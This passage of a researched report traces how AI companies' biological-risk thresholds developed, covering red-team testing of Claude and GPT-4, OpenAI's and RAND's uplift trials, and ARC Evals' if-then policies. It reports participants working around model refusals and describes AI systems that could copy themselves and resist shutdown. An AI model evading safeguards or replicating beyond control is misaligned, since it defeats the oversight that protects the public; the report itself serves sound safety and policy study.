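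Gryphon and the developers then tried to measure how fast the models were improving by testing versions that imitated the abilities of models from several months or a year earlier, asking more than a dozen questions 10,000 times. These versions did significantly worse than the current models. Casagrande inferred that the errors would become rarer in the next generation, perhaps within a year. He thought a study a year earlier would probably have found little risk, and one a year later might have found models that could really help an attacker.

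The repeated questions make the improvement hard to dismiss as luck, although Casagrande gave no scores. The forecast is less well supported, because a comparison with earlier versions shows the direction of change but not how long it will continue, and better answers to a fixed list of questions might not make an attacker more likely to succeed.

Anthropic published its own account, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, in July 2023. It did not name Gryphon, but Semafor reported the connection that November and said Anthropic would not comment further on the findings. Anthropic said that biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours over six months testing its model through a secure connection, without the monitoring and enforcement that protected the public version. That is at least several times as long as any one GPT-4 tester spent on all subjects. The experts first worked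 with Anthropic on threat models, deciding what information was dangerous, how an attacker would combine it, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers had to be to matter.

The last of those questions is nearly the same as asking where to put a threshold, and Anthropic did not publish the answer. It reported that larger models were more capable and that the model sometimes gave sophisticated, accurate information at an expert level. This was rare in most of the areas studied but more common in some. Anthropic concluded that language models without protections could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone and do some tasks that would otherwise be impossible. It believed both effects were small but growing fast, and expected serious risk within two to three years.

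The team had not measured the effects it was describing. In the same post, Anthropic listed a comparison between language models and search engines as an important future experiment. In December, Casagrande told the senators that nobody had yet run a large enough comparison to show how much the models would help an attacker. In the summer of 2023, the belief that Claude offered something beyond the internet therefore rested on the judgment of specialists who knew what was easy to find. Such judgment is valuable, but it can overestimate or underestimate a model's effect, and researchers usually check for such errors with a control group.

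Gryphon's financial interest is another reason for care, because it sells this kind of testing and gains business if AI companies think the danger is close. But Casagrande volunteered the main weakness of his evidence to the Senate and, as shown below, put his name to a trial that found only a small effect. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than the financial interest, because independent biologists cannot see the questions and answers to judge whether he was right to be "surprised and dismayed" by them.

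In response to the testing, Anthropic changed Claude's training so that the model better distinguished harmful from harmless uses of biology, and added filters to make it harder for someone to collect a series of expert-level answers. These measures reduced the problem without requiring a threshold, and it was still an open question how much more protection a given increase in capability would require.

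### The White House briefing and the Senate

Anthropic let Casagrande take his findings to the government before the six months were over. According to Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons*, he went to the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next to the White House, in April 2023. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes a black box, slightly larger than a Rubik's Cube, that held a dozen test tubes containing the ingredients of a potential pandemic agent. Casagrande, a former United Nations weapons inspector, told officials that chatbots could help terrorists choose agents and obtain materials, and might soon help design worse agents.

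*Biological weapons from AI?*, a 2024 post on the blog Chemjobber, reproduces more of the article. Claude had suggested the agent and given tips on buying the DNA. Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist behind the classroom exercise, made the purchase for Casagrande. The ingredients could not infect anyone without technical laboratory work.

The chemist who writes Chemjobber was scornful: "God it's easy to fool non-scientists." On this view, the tubes proved nothing, and university libraries would help an attacker more than a chatbot would. The objection is fair about the box. The purchase showed that suppliers would sell the material to an MIT professor, who is not a novice, and the box left out the skilled work of turning that material into a virus. The rubric and the tests on older versions were better evidence, but they were harder to show in a meeting. Bloomberg's reporters credit the box with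 alerting officials to the danger.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented the findings to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023, the day before Anthropic published its own account. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) said that some steps towards a biological attack need knowledge "that cannot be found on Google or in textbooks". He said current systems could supply part of it, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a substantial risk that, unless developers added protections, AI systems would supply all of it and greatly increase the number of people able to carry out a large attack.

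His reason for expecting fast progress was not specific to biology. He proposed a rough measure of a model's power, the number of chips used in training multiplied by their speed and by the efficiency of the algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling every year. Together, those rates give growth of roughly six- to twentyfold a year. No one knew how much of that growth would turn into useful help for an attacker, so the figure makes the forecast plausible but doesn't establish when it would come true.

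The forecast supports a rule that takes effect when a model becomes capable enough, rather than a ban on today's models, because it describes a danger that current models do not pose and later ones might. Amodei did not propose capability thresholds to the senators. He asked for tests at regular points during training, with priority for biology and other national security risks, and for a law requiring new models to meet set standards before release. Eight weeks later Anthropic published its own policy, which used "search engines and textbooks" as the baseline for judging a model's help. Amodei's remark about Google and textbooks makes it likely that the baseline came out of the biology project, but it does not show whether Gryphon or Anthropic's staff first framed it that way.

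Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* reported that senators from both parties at the hearing were alarmed that unskilled people might use AI to make biological weapons. Amodei had described the study to them only in very general terms and offered the details in private.

Amodei's forecast was a partial success. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, published in September 2026, Anthropic said its 2025 evaluations had shown that its older models could not yet help meaningfully with dangerous biological research, but that its current models were more capable. A forum post, *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, reports that Anthropic placed Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, above its threshold for help with known weapons and below the one for new weapons. The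 launch came just under three years after Amodei spoke, at the late end of his range. However, significant help with known weapons is less than supplying every missing piece, and Anthropic made both the prediction and the assessment.

Alarm among specialists has since spread well beyond one firm. Dozens of experts told the New York Times that AI is one of several technologies that have meaningfully increased the risk by widening the pool of people who could do harm (*AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, carried by The Star, 2026).

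### OpenAI's trial with 100 participants

The experiment that Anthropic had wanted appeared on 31 January 2024, from its competitor. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial that compared people using the internet with people using the internet and GPT-4. It was larger than any earlier human study of AI and biological risk that OpenAI knew of. (Gryphon had also helped the research institute RAND with a smaller planning experiment.)

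The 100 participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. Each participant worked alone in a supervised session of up to five hours on five written tasks, one for each of five stages of creating a biological threat. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students with GPT-4 used the standard version, which sometimes refused.

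Gryphon's specialists wrote the tasks and scoring rubrics, trained the participants and handled the ethics review. Casagrande is one of the study's thirteen authors. A Gryphon virologist marked the answers without knowing which participants had used GPT-4, a second outside expert confirmed the marks, and an automated grader checked them again. The markers scored each answer out of ten for accuracy, meaning it included all the key steps, and out of ten for completeness, meaning it included the details needed to carry them out. They also scored innovation, and OpenAI recorded how long each task took and how hard the participants found it.

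| Group | Version of GPT-4 | Mean gain in accuracy, out of 10 | Mean gain in completeness, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Research version, no refusals | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Students | Standard version | 0.25 | 0.41 |

OpenAI summed this up as "at most a mild uplift". GPT-4 did not make people faster, make the tasks seem easier or lead to more inventive answers. The lack of time savings seems to conflict with the 2023 finding that GPT-4 cut hours from the testers' research, which OpenAI had then called a key source of risk. The trial's tasks took only 20 to 30 minutes each on average, so GPT-4 could not have saved hours on them, but the informal 2023 comparison may also have overstated the effect.

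None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for making up to 50 comparisons, across five measures, five tasks and two groups. A study that makes many comparisons will probably find some apparent effects by luck, so the correction holds each result to a stricter standard. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that and needed no correction. Both analyses are defensible. The correction protects against reporting a danger that does not exist, but OpenAI itself pointed out that missing a real danger is the greater concern for a warning system. With 25 people in each arm, the trial could detect only very large effects, so the lack of significant results is weak reassurance.

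The trial has a more awkward flaw for setting a non-expert threshold: the students, who are the people that threshold is about, used the version of the model with refusals. Some spent a lot of their time trying to get around its protections, and about 10% of the student conversations included a refusal or error, compared with about 1% of the experts'. So novices didn't get the test without safeguards that OpenAI had promised in its framework the month before. The trial also can't show whether the experts gained more because they knew what to ask or because their model refused less.

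OpenAI listed other limits. The students had a median age of 25 and more experience than it had intended. Participants worked alone, GPT-4 had no access to browsing or other tools, and some people who could have used GPT-4 did not. A few limits came from the danger of the subject. OpenAI kept the number of participants down partly to avoid teaching more people about biological threats, and gave each task a different biological agent so that nobody would learn a whole process. It also checked criminal records, required confidentiality agreements and watched the experts in person. A larger trial would give a clearer answer but teach more people the material, so the evidence in this field will probably stay weaker than a statistician would want.

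The participants' search histories showed that dangerous biological information, including troubleshooting advice, was easy to find online, which OpenAI had not expected. Because biological terrorism is nevertheless rare, OpenAI reasoned that attackers are more likely to be held back by a lack of access to laboratories and skills. This is closer to the view of the sceptics about tacit knowledge than to Amodei's testimony, which stressed knowledge that cannot be found on Google. The two statements do not strictly conflict, because Amodei was speaking of certain difficult steps and OpenAI of the material in general. But they emphasise different obstacles, and Gryphon had worked on both projects.

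OpenAI also tried to decide how large a gain would matter. It treated an accuracy score of 8 out of 10 as the point of concern and counted how many people reached it. More people did so with GPT-4 on almost every task, but the differences were not statistically significant. OpenAI tried other cut-offs, but very few people scored 9 or 10 on any task except the first. A score of 8 out of 10 on a written test is the closest these three projects came to a numerical threshold, and OpenAI did not connect it to the "high" level or any other. It wrote that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous, and that the answer would probably change as laboratory technology became easier to obtain.

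The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that OpenAI continued to work with Gryphon after the trial, testing its next model later in 2024 with tasks and rubrics designed with the firm. This time OpenAI compared the internet with both the standard model and a research version that did not refuse requests. GPT-4o also scored 69% on one of OpenAI's automatic tests, which covered tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. A later product, ChatGPT agent, was the first that OpenAI classed as "high" in biology and chemistry, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan*.

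### Did the experts write any thresholds?

Gryphon may have done more than test models in three cases. One is the series of workshops with unnamed biosecurity experts that Anthropic promised in its September 2023 policy. Casagrande wrote in December that Gryphon had run workshops for Anthropic in which more than 20 specialists discussed dangerous scenarios and the knowledge gaps a future model could fill. These are very probably the same workshops, or at least part of the same project.

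Their stated purpose, however, was to give Anthropic a list of misuses so that it could train its models not to help with them. The list went far beyond weapons to include damage to ecosystems and the disruption of laboratories. Casagrande hoped it would stop the field from taking too narrow a view of safety. A threshold about weapons is narrow by design, so most of the list could not have gone into one.

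Another possible contribution is the set of "Red Lines" that Gryphon was developing for the capabilities of language models. Margaret Rush, Gryphon's chief scientific officer, described them in *IARPA BENGAL Lightning Talk* (Rush, 2023), slides she presented to an American intelligence research agency on 24 October 2023. A model would cross a line when the risk of its enabling the misuse of biology probably outweighed its benefits to science and society. Gryphon was working with government bodies and three leading developers, which Rush did not name, and expected industry to use the lines to guide development and testing. Casagrande's statement also mentions "biosecurity policies" for language models among the firm's services.

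So at least one group of hired experts was trying to write thresholds while the companies were writing theirs. Anthropic's first policy had come out five weeks earlier, so it could not have drawn on the finished red lines, though Anthropic may have heard early versions. The red lines could have influenced OpenAI's framework in December and Google DeepMind's the following May. The slides do not give the text of any red line, so the wording can't be compared. The general form does differ, because Gryphon proposed weighing risks against benefits, while the companies' biological thresholds describe only the help a model gives. The companies consider benefits later, if at all, when they decide how to respond.

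The last possible trace is in OpenAI's definition of a novice. The definition's introductory biology course closely matches what the trial required of its students, and the framework's mock scorecard describes a very similar test. The staff who drafted the framework evidently had this kind of experiment in mind. They may have recruited students to fit a definition they had already chosen, or written the definition around people they could recruit and test. Gryphon helped run the trial, so it may have had a say in either case. The results did not settle how much help would be too much, which OpenAI listed as an unsolved problem when it published them.

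## What RAND, other policy institutes and governments added

Gryphon's specialists judged Claude in 2023 without a control group, so they could not measure how much the model added to an internet search. RAND, an American research institute best known for its defence work, was then running an experiment with a control group. RAND staff also studied how to protect model weights and advised the White House on an executive order. These projects related to different parts of the thresholds, and RAND's influence is much easier to trace in some than in others.

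### RAND's planning experiment

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested whether a chatbot helps people plan a biological attack. Twelve teams of three researchers played non-state attackers in the summer of 2023. The four scenarios involved a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company working to an adversary's advantage. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each had the internet and one of two language models. RAND did not name the models, so that readers would not draw conclusions about particular products.

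Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan. The organisers aimed to give every team a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone familiar with language models. Gryphon helped design the study and supplied 18 of its 45 participants.

Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They met for two days, heard the reasons for the lowest and highest scores, and then scored again. Mouton and colleagues combined the biological score *B* and the operational score *O* into a "viability" score, √(*B* × *O*). A plan that scored 3 on both got 3.0, but one that scored 5 for biology and 1 for operations got only 2.2, because good biology is little use to an attacker who can't carry out the attack.

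| Teams | Biological feasibility | Operational feasibility | Viability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4.13 | 3.06 | 3.52 |
| Internet and model A | 3.63 | 3.94 | 3.64 |
| Internet and model B | 3.13 | 2.81 | 2.96 |

On average, the teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower than those without. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. The experts rated none of the 12 plans satisfactory. The models gave some troubling answers, but Mouton and colleagues found that these generally matched what anyone could read online.

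RAND's experiment could have missed a real effect. RAND estimated that it could detect a change of about one point in viability, and that it would have needed ten times as many teams to establish a difference of 0.22. OpenAI later measured a gain of 0.88 out of ten in accuracy among experts using GPT-4. The scales differ, but RAND could easily have missed an effect of roughly that size.

The models also had their safeguards on. Model A refused so many questions that its teams went back to search engines, and users of model B lost time checking its answers. The companies' frameworks are about what a model can do once someone has removed its safeguards, which RAND did not test. Walsh (2024), reviewing the experiment in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, pointed out that a study a company pays for will look like a conflict of interest, but independent institutes do not automatically get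 access to unreleased or modified models.

The participants most relevant to a non-expert threshold were two extra teams with little knowledge of biology or language models. Both had access to a model, and their plans ranked last and third from last among the 15 teams. No team of novices worked with the internet alone, so there is no way to tell how much the models helped these two teams, if at all.

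The best plan came from another late addition, a team skilled at getting round safeguards. It scored 5.24, but only four experts marked it, and it did not go through the group discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues found from the chat logs that the team owed its biology score mainly to careful reading of academic papers. They concluded that a team's make-up mattered more than whether it had a model.

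RAND's publicity claimed more than its study showed. Its newsletter of 25 January 2024, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), said that existing models could not help with a biological attack. Walsh objected to a similar line in the press release because the study had covered only planning. The full report is more careful and accepts that its results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". Also in January 2024, a US commission on biotechnology similarly found that language models did not significantly increase the risk because they offered nothing new beyond the internet, according to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024).

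### The complaint about thin citations

Some readers had already noticed how little controlled evidence there was. In early November 2023, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn checked every citation on biological risk in a policy paper that argued for banning powerful open-source language models. *Propaganda or Science* concluded that none of them supported the paper's case well. The best evidence was Anthropic's account of its own testing, which rested on data outsiders could not see. The rest led back to one experiment without a control group, almost certainly the MIT classroom exercise.

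People who replied accepted much of the criticism. One commenter on *Propaganda or Science* agreed that current models seemed of little use to terrorists and that the papers lacked the necessary experiments, but thought 1a3orn had exaggerated in places and understated the case for risk. The commenter still favoured testing models for biological ability before they became useful to an attacker. *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* (freedomandutility, 2023) endorsed the criticism of overconfident policy papers and asked for better experiments, perhaps by the British and American government AI safety institutes. Some researchers who had tested an open model with its safeguards removed accepted that, without a search-engine control, their work did not show a significant increase in risk from current models, but they stood by their warning about future ones.

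1a3orn's complaint is a strong argument against a ban on open models, which would have immediate drawbacks and is meant to prevent a danger nobody had measured. It is a weaker argument against a capability threshold, because a threshold requires little of developers until a model reaches it. But it is still a reason to doubt any claim to know where the threshold belongs, because tests without a control group cannot measure uplift.

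### Did the null result change anything?

RAND's result gave the companies a reason to drop biology from their frameworks, or at least to wait, but none of them did. OpenAI had published its framework five weeks before RAND's final report. Google DeepMind published its framework four months after the report and still included biological thresholds. Its footnote listing earlier work on such policies does not include RAND's experiment.

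RAND's finding that the models of summer 2023 did not help with attack planning meant that those models were below the threshold, as Anthropic and OpenAI already believed. To undermine the threshold itself, RAND would have had to show that later models could not help either. Mouton and colleagues did not know whether attack planning was just beyond the models' abilities or would always be beyond them.

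RAND may have had more influence on how companies measure uplift. In its interim report of October 2023, Mouton and colleagues set out a method for comparing people who had only the internet with people who also had a model, and left the practical effect for later. OpenAI used the same comparison in its mock scorecard in December 2023 and in the trial it published in January 2024 with Gryphon's help. RAND does not deserve all the credit, though, because Anthropic had already listed a comparison with search engines as a priority in July 2023.

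RAND's later publications express more concern. On 31 December 2025 it published the paper by Brent and McKelvey, who questioned Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and concluded that these 2024 models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anthropic first treated a model as having crossed its threshold for known weapons in May 2025, when it did so provisionally and as a precaution for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's first "high" model in biology, ChatGPT agent, also came after ChatGPT-4o. If Brent and McKelvey are right, both companies recognised the danger late. Llama is a further problem because anyone can download it and no company can restore its safeguards afterwards.

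However, their evidence differs in kind from that of the 2023 experiment. They judged the accuracy of the models' answers in their own conversations, while Mouton and colleagues compared what teams produced. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with models from mid-2025 did no better on the core tasks than novices without them, which shows why the difference matters. RAND published the paper in a series for expert perspectives, so it is not an official correction of the earlier study.

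In 2026 RAND turned to AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. Its *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026) tested eight agents on designing DNA segments, working with a DNA synthesiser and writing laboratory protocols. Performance varied, but every agent produced a biologically coherent design in at least some attempts. In June, Lee, Worland and colleagues found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026) that seven agents could manage the first steps of using specialised biology software. That could reduce the expertise a person needs to use such tools, as Sandbrink had expected in 2023. Lee and colleagues recommended testing next whether agents can also do the design work.

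In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a statistical method from exam design that estimates how well each question separates stronger candidates from weaker ones. They found that many biology questions now provide little information about the models. Recent gains are concentrated in the hard tasks that researchers think matter most for real-world risk, so a company that relied on the older questions could miss a model's progress toward its threshold.

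### How RAND's work on model weights entered the frameworks

RAND's clearest contribution to the companies' policies concerns security. A developer that sets a capability threshold must also decide how well to guard a model that crosses it, and a RAND team was working on that question in 2023. Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav, Ajay Karpur, Jeff Alstott and Jason Matheny, RAND's president, published an interim report that year. Anthropic consulted them on security measures for its September policy while they were still working on the report.

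The final version, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, followed in 2024. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm that Lahav runs, lists the final version's main elements as 38 distinct ways of attacking a company's weights, a range of attackers from opportunistic criminals to the best-funded state operations, and five security levels. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, the speaker described level 1 as enough to stop amateurs, level 3 as protection against criminal syndicates or insiders, and level 5 as protection for a company that is a state's top target.

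Google DeepMind cites these levels in its own framework. A company can use them to state how much security a capability needs without inventing a scale, and outsiders can use them to compare companies' promises. The levels don't define how much biological help is too much. Even when a threshold concerns help to non-experts, the right level of security depends on what professional thieves can do. A novice who wants help with a weapon is very unlikely to be able to steal a frontier model, but somebody far more capable could steal it and pass it on.

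Anthropic later cited the same research as one reason for separating what it would do alone from what it recommended to the whole industry, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial summary of the company's announcement of version 3.0. RAND had called protection against state-level attackers "currently not possible" and thought it would require help from national security agencies. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extended the approach to the methods behind AI models, which are harder to protect because an employee can reveal some of them in a short conversation.

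### RAND's part in the executive order and its ties to Anthropic

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. RAND "played a critical role" in drafting it, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), which relayed a report in Politico. The report linked RAND's work to the order's reporting requirements and to RAND's funding from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. RAND's spokesman replied that the institute exists to research important topics and share its findings.

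RAND's role could have been "critical" without RAND being in charge, since officials often ask outside specialists for draft language. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, based on interviews with the White House aide Bruce Reed, credits Reed with leading the work. The passage of the order closest to RAND's research, quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, required developers to tell the government who holds a model's weights and how they protect them. The subject matches RAND's security work, but that is weak evidence that RAND wrote the passage. The order's biological wording cannot have rested on the final results of RAND's experiment, which came out three months later.

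Matheny connects most of these projects. Besides running RAND and co-writing the interim report on weights, he was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors. Anthropic described the trust publicly on 19 September 2023, the day its scaling policy took effect. Matheny stepped down that December, and Anthropic said he did so to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. He was therefore a trustee when his colleagues ran the biological experiment, Anthropic consulted the security team and the president signed the order, but he had left by the time RAND published its final results.

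The trustees had no financial stake in Anthropic, and nothing suggests that Matheny wrote any part of its policy. Still, the overlap makes RAND a less independent source for Anthropic's security measures than a reader of the 2023 policy might suppose. Bias is harder to see in the biological experiment. Matheny had encouraged RAND to study AI and biological risk, but an institute eager to support Anthropic's warnings would have been unlikely to publicise a finding of no effect.

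The arguments over money have continued. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reported that Moskovitz moved his own stake in Anthropic, by then worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. In the same article, Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior staff. Shared funding helps explain why the same people and ideas appear in so many of these documents, but it doesn't show that a funder chose any company's wording.

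### Other policy institutes

Other institutes, including the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wrote about AI and biology in these years, but nothing in the public record connects any of them to the text of a company's threshold. The Johns Hopkins centre has evidence of influencing a different safeguard, the screening of DNA orders, which makes an attack harder regardless of what information a chatbot can provide. Its *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* notes that the federal plan adopted one of the centre's main recommendations, that federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers who screen orders and customers.

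People from these institutes may still have influenced the thresholds in private, for instance as some of the unnamed specialists at Anthropic's workshops.

### What governments wrote, and when

The first government text came before any of the frameworks. On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, with biosecurity and cybersecurity listed as leading examples of the risks. In the fuller version, the companies agreed to consider how a system might "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use". It does not specify how far a barrier must fall before a company has to act.

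The table places the government texts among the companies' frameworks.

| Date | Text | What it says about the danger | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | White House commitments | Systems may lower barriers to making, acquiring or using weapons | Testing before release |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic's policy | Non-state attackers may gain more from a model than from search engines and textbooks | Stronger safeguards |
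| 27 October 2023 | British guidance on capability scaling | Companies should set their own thresholds in advance | Safeguards agreed beforehand |
| 30 October 2023 | US executive order | A model may make CBRN weapons much easier for "non-experts" | Reports to the government |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Biotechnology is an area of special concern | International cooperation |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI's framework | A model may help anyone with basic training create a CBRN threat | No release until protections reduce the risk |
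| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind's framework | A model may help non-experts or experts with biological threats | Stronger security and limits on release |

The executive order comes closest to a company threshold. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" covers models that pose a serious risk, for example by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons. That phrase specifies an actor, a task and a rough amount of help. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against misuse, much as companies judge a model without its protections. However, developers of such models only had to inform the government, not withhold the models.

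The order came seven weeks before OpenAI's framework and more than six months before Google DeepMind's, so either company could have borrowed from it. The word "non-experts" is too common to show that they did, and OpenAI's reference to an introductory biology course has no equivalent in the order.

The list of tasks is a slightly better clue. The July commitments and the order both cover the stages from designing a weapon to using it, whereas OpenAI's December framework mentions only creating a threat. The 2026 Anthropic threshold quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* covers people with "basic technical backgrounds" who "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, which spans much the same stages as the order. Anthropic may have had the government's wording in mind, but such lists are standard in arms control, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbade states to develop,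 produce, stockpile or acquire such weapons.

For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the order set the reporting threshold at 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower than for other models. The companies' biological thresholds include no equivalent. Officials were evidently worried about specialised design tools as well as chatbots. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

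The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union agreed at Britain's AI Safety Summit, is much vaguer. Its signatories, including China, were "especially concerned" about risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, which shows how widely governments had accepted biology as a priority. But the declaration does not distinguish novices from experts or define a dangerous level of help, so a company could not have drafted a threshold from it.

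British officials had more effect on the form of the policies. Before the summit they asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies, and OpenAI described its plans in a post that October. On 27 October the government issued *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, which included a section on "responsible capability scaling". It advised companies to set thresholds before they reached them, attach safeguards to each one, and be ready to pause if the safeguards were not in place, but let them choose the levels themselves.

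Google DeepMind cited the guidance in May 2024 and used its phrase "Responsible Capability Scaling" when thanking METR for expert help. The officials had earlier work to draw on, since Anthropic's policy and the ARC Evals post were already public when the guidance appeared.

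## How ARC Evals supplied the if-then rule

Earlier in 2023, ARC Evals, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had worked out the kind of if-then rule that appeared in the British guidance, and it was helping companies adopt it. Its staff specialised in testing whether AI systems could act on their own and relied on other people's research for biology. They told companies what to do once a model became dangerous, but mostly left others to define how much biological help counted as dangerous.

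### The people behind the rule

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) after running OpenAI's language model alignment team, which worked on making models behave as people intend (Filan 2021). ARC Evals, led by Beth Barnes, began as ARC's testing team. According to METR's blog, the team announced on 19 September 2023, the day Anthropic's policy took effect, that it would leave ARC, and it took the name METR that December.

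OpenAI (2023) reported in an update for Britain's AI Safety Summit that ARC had tested GPT-4 before its release to see whether it could copy itself and gather resources without human help. Early versions did poorly. Other outside testers examined whether the model could help with weapons. Specialists in autonomy and specialists in weapons were therefore already working separately before any company had a framework.

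Chris Painter, METR's policy director, says in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (2025) that METR formulated its request to companies in early 2023 with input from Christiano and other advisers. The post that made the idea public on 26 September credits Christiano with much of its "intellectual content and design" and thanks Painter and Holden Karnofsky for help with framing and language. Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in *We're Not Ready* (October 2023) that he had spent much of the previous few months trying to get companies to adopt such policies.

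ARC Evals called these commitments responsible scaling policies. The term "if-then commitment" came later. Karnofsky took it from another paper and popularised it in his Carnegie Endowment primer.

### What the post asked developers to do

METR defines a responsible scaling policy as one that states what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when continuing to release or improve models would be too dangerous until those protections get better. A good policy has five parts. The right-hand column of the table applies them to biological weapons, using the post's example for the parts it covers.

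| Part | What the developer has to decide | Applied to biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Which abilities would make it unsafe to continue | The model can guide would-be terrorists through laboratory work in detail |
| Protections | Which safeguards are needed to contain the risk | Refusals, monitoring and secure weights |
| Evaluation | How to catch early warning signs | Regular tests of the model's ability to help |
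| Response | Whether it will pause if its protections are not ready | No release, or no further development, until they are |
| Accountability | How others can check that it keeps its word | Outside criticism, and no rushed or hidden changes to the policy |

The companies had already agreed at the White House in July to test their models for biological risk, but they had not said what they would do if a model failed. Under ARC Evals' rule, the developer decides its response beforehand, when it has no finished product waiting for release.

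In the biological example, the developer must prevent all users, including its own staff, from getting the model's help with a biological weapon. It must also guard the weights well enough that nobody can steal them and get around those restrictions. If it cannot prevent misuse, it must not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot prevent theft, it must secure the weights as well as it can and stop building models with such abilities until its security improves.

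The penalties differ because the dangers begin at different times. Users can misuse a model only once they have access to it, but a thief can take the weights as soon as they exist. Painter compares misuse to coming in by the front door and theft to using a back or side door.

Company policies pair the same two protections. Anthropic's first policy has "deployment" measures against misuse and "containment" measures that include protecting weights, while Google's has separate scales for deployment and security. By March 2025, METR (2025) was comparing twelve companies' policies on elements that included capability thresholds and the security of model weights. ARC Evals may not have been the first to think of the pairing, since Anthropic published it a week earlier, after the two had worked together. But ARC Evals' post explains most plainly why a biological threshold needs both.

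ARC Evals also expected the ability to help with weapons to arrive alongside very useful abilities, such as helping with medical research. Under the rule, a developer that could prevent misuse and theft could keep offering such a model. This made the rule easier for a company to accept than a ban on models with advanced biological knowledge.

The example refers to "strong capabilities in this area" but does not specify the attacker's level of education, a baseline or the required improvement over that baseline. A company could take the structure of its biological threshold from this post, but it would have to find the specific level of capability elsewhere.

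The post's other worked example, which draws on ARC Evals' own research, is autonomous replication and adaptation, an AI system's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. ARC Evals warned that criminals or hostile states could release such systems as adaptable computer worms, which might grow to millions of copies and be impractical to shut down. A developer whose model had this ability, but whose security was too weak, might have to confine the model to extremely secure settings or pause development. For an AI that could cause human extinction, or automate AI research and so hasten that danger, ARC Evals suggested that a policy might commit to pausing indefinitely.

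ARC Evals hoped to win support both from people who wanted a moratorium and from people who thought the dangers were far off. Someone who doubts that a chatbot will ever help a novice build a weapon loses little by agreeing to act if one does. Painter says such a promise also changes how a company spends its money, because executives who see safety and security as secondary may invest more in them if a lack of protections could hold up the next model. According to Karnofsky's primer, Anthropic reported a similar effect, with several of its teams having to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time.

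### Karnofsky's criteria for choosing a threshold

ARC Evals gave two examples but no method for deciding which abilities deserved such a rule. Karnofsky offered one in December 2024. He called the capability that triggers the safeguards a "tripwire" and proposed five criteria for a good one:

1. The ability fits a plausible danger scenario, in which the model adds to the risks society already faces.
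2. Reducing the risk to a low level could require safeguards that are difficult to build.
3. Without those safeguards the damage could be very high. Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.
4. The description is clear enough to guide the design of "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could run in practice.
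5. The ability might emerge relatively soon.

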